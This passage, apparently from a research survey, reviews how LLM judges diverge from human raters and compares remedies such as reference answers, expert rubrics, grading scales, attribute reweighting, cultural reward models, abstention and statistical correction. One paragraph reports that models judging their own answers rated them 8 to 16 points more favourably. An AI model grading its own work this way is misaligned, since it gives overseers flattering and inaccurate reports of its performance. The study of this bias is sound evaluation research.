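Contreras found weak evidence that models have a common idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. This pattern appeared in only one of five traits and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

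Missing knowledge is a better-supported explanation in cultural and expert tasks, where judges did much better once they received the accepted answer or an expert's checklist. But this improvement doesn't fully distinguish missing knowledge from weighing criteria differently than people do, because a checklist both supplies facts and shows which criteria matter.

Different experiments could tell the three explanations apart:

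- **Noise:** Researchers can collect many more ratings per item and ask some raters to score the same items again later. If noise is the cause, the judges' scores should come close to the average of a large group.
- **Missing knowledge:** Researchers can give the judge a relevant fact without saying how it should affect the score, and give it an irrelevant fact of the same length as a control. If only the relevant fact brings the scores closer to people's, the judge lacked that knowledge or had failed to recall it.
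- **Different weights:** Judges and people can rate each quality separately, such as whether advice is affordable, before giving an overall score. If they agree on the separate qualities but not on the overall score, they are weighing them differently.

The Kannada question would suit the last experiment well. If judges and people agree that an answer ignores the risk of retaliation, but only people give it a lower score for that, giving the judge more information about rural health centres is unlikely to help.

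## What makes a judge more reliable

The right remedy depends on why a judge's ratings differ from people's. Available remedies change what the judge is given, how it answers, how it is trained, when it abstains, or how people use its scores.

### Reference answers

A judge has trouble grading answers to questions that it can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's overall agreement with people can look high even when it struggles on these questions. The paper's remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. The quality of this reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better when it had good references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

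References also help newer judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", a fast type of judge, on JudgeBench, where every item has an objectively correct verdict. With a reference, 11 reached 90% to 93% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. But references help only when a question has a single right answer. One of these models scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist on a test of following precise instructions, which many replies can satisfy.

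A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The table compares the judge's verdicts with people's.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge accepted 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones. Its grades would therefore give GPT-4o an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% when people graded the answers. Some of the answers it rejected were true but less specific than the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that the riddle judges had trouble with valid alternative answers, and that averaging several judges doesn't remove the problem. If a question has several good answers, the reference should list them.

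A judge can also use its own answer as the reference, as GPT-4 did when grading maths. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that most models' skill at answering questions only weakly predicted their skill at judging answers, and that this method strengthened the link. The method lets a developer choose a judge by how well it answers, but it gives the judge no new knowledge, so a judge that gets a riddle wrong will grade other answers against its own mistake.

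### Criteria written by experts

For open-ended questions, expert-written criteria can replace a reference, as the clinicians' criteria did in HealthBench. On 101 professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each agreed with individual experts on whether a reply met a criterion (κ = 0.60) about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.59). In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge agreed less with two human reviewers (0.69 and 0.64) than the reviewers did with each other (0.82), though that check covered only 11 questions.

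A criterion can still be unclear about how much an answer must do to meet it. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was slightly lenient, but three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than experts, probably because the two groups treated partly met criteria differently.

Allowing partial credit doesn't solve this. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement with people by macro F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when judges could answer only yes or no, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Much of this gap may come from the measure, since random guessing among equally common options would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Splitting a broad criterion into several yes-or-no points is probably safer, such as replacing "Explains the risks" with one criterion per risk.

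A developer might instead ask a model to clarify the criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score summaries, medical conversations and chat replies, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's α), but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. When judges disagree about a clause, the experts who wrote it need to explain what they meant.

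### The grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items from six benchmarks. Everyone scored every item on three scales, with fractions allowed on all of them. The table shows how well the models' average scores agreed with the students', measured by intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one side consistently scores higher.

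| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot replies (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

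The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so small differences within a row mean little. The task mattered far more than the scale. Moving from 0–10 to 0–5 raised overall agreement by 0.05, but even on the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.28 higher for toxicity than for summaries. Some of the improvement may come from the students, who agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale.

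A model's scores also don't convert reliably from one scale to another. On MT-Bench, average agreement among the three sets of scores from the same model was only 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was 0.48. A developer who changes the scale mid-project therefore can't safely compare the old scores with the new ones. The 0–5 scale is a sensible default, though its advantage is small.

### Learning which qualities matter

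Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separate what a judge perceives in two replies from how much each quality counts in its verdict. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public sources. For each pair, 21 judges chose the better reply and also stated which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. The researchers then modelled the probability that a judge prefers reply A as

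$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{87}w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ records which reply has more of attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. The constant $b$ allows for a general lean towards A or B, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding those where a judge was undecided or changed its answer when the replies were reordered. This suggests that models often disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. But different weights can't explain why judges who preferred different replies agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct.

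Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for them from reference labels, to bring the judge closer to a chosen standard. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs held back for testing, and all 21 judges improved. They also compared this reweighting with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, for four of the judges.

| Judge | Unchanged | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
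|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning when there were few labels, but with all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges. Learning 87 weights takes less data than adjusting a whole model, which may help explain why a few thousand human judgments improved the judges so little in the Indian-language training experiments. Even so, with only 32 labels per source, reweighting made two of the four judges slightly worse.

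Of the 17 sources of labels, nine record human preferences, two contain AI preferences, and six are benchmarks with their own labels. Style differences in one benchmark, RM-Bench, make its labels unusually easy to predict, and excluding it lowers the average gain from 5.5 to 4.0 points. Even after reweighting, the average judge contradicts more than a quarter of the labels.

The full method also takes 174 calls per pair, because the judge compares it on 87 attributes in both orders. Using only the six most important attributes kept most of the gain (2.5 to 4.8 points, compared with 3.5 to 5.7 for the full method). Listing the same six in a rubric, without weights, gained 1.2 to 3.0 points.

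A single set of weights represents a single standard, even when the public is divided. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) instead trains judges to match the whole distribution of human labels, but most datasets have only one label per item.

### Training on unstated cultural norms

In one scenario from *CRISP*, a colleague receives a gift at a farewell in a German workplace. The norm in the data is to open it in front of the group. General reward models preferred a reply that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private, which is polite but goes against the norm.

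The researchers trained a reward model to recognise such cases. They took 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn them into scenarios that hint at a norm without stating it. After filtering, 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures remained. Various models wrote replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, scored them from 1 to 5. The smaller reward model was then trained to predict, without the norm, which of two replies had the higher score.

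To test the result, the researchers generated 16 replies to each question and had different reward models pick the best. The table shows the average quality of the picks on two benchmarks.

| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, large | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
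| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

NormCompass favours CRISP, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored both CRISP's training data and the NormCompass test. CultureForest is better evidence, although some of the same researchers built it. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random choice.

The difference was larger when the reward models were used to train chatbots. Training Qwen3-4B with CRISP's larger model raised its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 57.6, while training with a general reward model of the same size cut it to 24.0. Combining CRISP with a reward for basing the answer on the relevant norm raised the score to 60.3. CRISP did not improve the CultureForest score of Qwen3-8B, which started at 60.1. On NormCompass, training with CRISP alone helped most when a chatbot had missed the norm, but made answers worse when the chatbot had already identified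 it clearly.

To check GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, two people scored 100 replies themselves. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.75, and theirs with each other at 0.71. As in the earlier test of explanations against stated norms, the two people saw the norm, so the check wouldn't reveal an error in the norm. A reward model trained this way would pass that error on to every chatbot trained with it.

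### Letting a judge abstain

A judge could also leave the cases it can't assess to a person. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges do this when they have the option. Five models answered 3,800 German medical questions by filling in a missing term. Ten physicians and nine model judges, who could all see a reference answer, marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

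The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at κ = 0.69, close to the 0.71 for a physician compared with the other nine. But neither it nor the second-best judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, ever abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.5% of answers overall. The other two, both small models, abstained more often, but one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained more on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

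On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini 3 Flash contradicted their consensus on about 12% of answers and flagged none of them. Telling a judge to abstain when it is unsure of its expertise is therefore a poor way to find its mistakes. The study didn't refer any cases to physicians, so it doesn't show how much referral would improve accuracy.

Testing this requires a comparison with random referral. Suppose a judge makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases and refers 100 cases to a physician who always decides correctly. Random referral would catch about 12 errors and raise accuracy from 88% to 89.2%. If the judge instead used a signal to choose the 100 cases, and 60 of them were errors, accuracy would rise to 94%. One possible signal is disagreement between judges, which an earlier example used to choose which riddle answers to send to native speakers.

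The German study also shows why a judge shouldn't grade its own answers. Four of the five models that both answered and judged rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Using a judge from a different model family avoids this bias.

### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

Many projects need an accurate total more than they need every verdict to be right. Suppose a judge calls 12% of 10,000 comments offensive. People rate a random 400 of them and call 18% offensive, while the judge calls 13% of the same 400 offensive. The judge's figure is 5 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the comments is

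$$\underbrace{12\%}_{\text{judge, all}}+\big(\underbrace{18\%}_{\text{people, sample}}-\underbrace{13\%}_{\text{judge, sample}}\big)=17\%$$

The estimate is 17% rather than 18% because the sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of offensive comments than the full set. The judge flagged 13% of the sample but 12% of all comments.

The judge can make the estimate more precise. Suppose it missed 28 of the 72 comments that people flagged and wrongly flagged 8 others, so that it disagreed with people on 9% of the sample. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 points for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 675 human labels instead of 400. If the judge disagreed with people on 15% of the sample, this simple correction would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

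*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In practice, the savings were smaller. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

Another approach, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops, uses the judge's error rates. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and accepts a share $r$ of all answers, then the true share of right answers is

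$$a=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, grading with references, accepted 83.4% of right answers and 10.3% of wrong ones. The judge put accuracy at 25.2%, which the formula corrects to (25.2 − 10.3) / (83.4 − 10.3) = 20.4%, the true accuracy. The match is exact because the error rates were measured on the same answers. On new material, the formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates.

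### Correcting each group separately

Offensiveness ratings need a separate correction for each group of raters, just as the African stories needed one for each community. Suppose that 320 of the 400 human ratings come from group A, which calls 15% of comments offensive, and 80 come from group B, which calls 30% offensive. The combined rate is the 18% in the example. The judge sees only the text, so assume that it flags 13% of the comments each group rated.

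| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, sample | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| Judge, sample | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Correction | +2 points | +17 points | +5 points |
| Corrected estimate | 14% | 29% | 17% |

The general correction would give 17% for both groups, 3 points too high for A and 12 points too low for B. Correcting each group separately avoids these errors, but with 80 ratings, group B's estimate still has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

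Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, collect more human ratings from the demographic groups whose ratings the judge predicts worst. They start with a random sample of ratings and train a small model to predict the judge's error from the rater's demographics. They then sample more often from groups with a high predicted error, updating the predictions after each batch. To keep this from skewing the result, they give a rating half as much weight if it was twice as likely to be selected.

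The test of the method used 200 of the 1,000 human ratings, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table gives the average error in the estimated offensiveness for each age group, in percentage points.

| Method | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples, uncorrected | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Corrected, random sample | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Corrected, more ratings where GPT-5.2 is worst | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

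Nearly all the benefit for the oldest group came from the correction itself. Directing more ratings to that group reduced its error by only another 0.4 points and tripled the error for the youngest. On politeness, the method reduced the oldest group's error more, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but again raised the average error, from 6.4 to 7.1. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve estimates for the hardest groups, not for everyone. The method also directs ratings to groups just because their members disagree with one another, since the judge's error is high there too. A developer with only a few hundred ratings may do as well by setting a minimum number for each group.

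### What each remedy changes

Reference answers and expert criteria supply missing knowledge when a judge is grading, and CRISP supplies it during training. Examples of thick errors mostly prompt a judge to use knowledge it already has. Reweighting changes how much each quality counts, and expert criteria do this in part, because they determine which qualities the judge considers. Fine-tuning on human labels can change both knowledge and weighting, but it needs far more data. Personas are meant to change the weighting but often shift it in the wrong direction. A new grading scale mainly changes how a judge converts its assessment into a number. A jury averages out only the errors its members don't share.

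Statistical correction only measures a judge's error, and abstention at best shows where errors are likely. The corrected estimate of 17% is closer to people's view than the judge's 12%, but the correction doesn't change the label on any comment. It is therefore enough for a platform that publishes a yearly figure, but not for one that uses the labels to remove comments.
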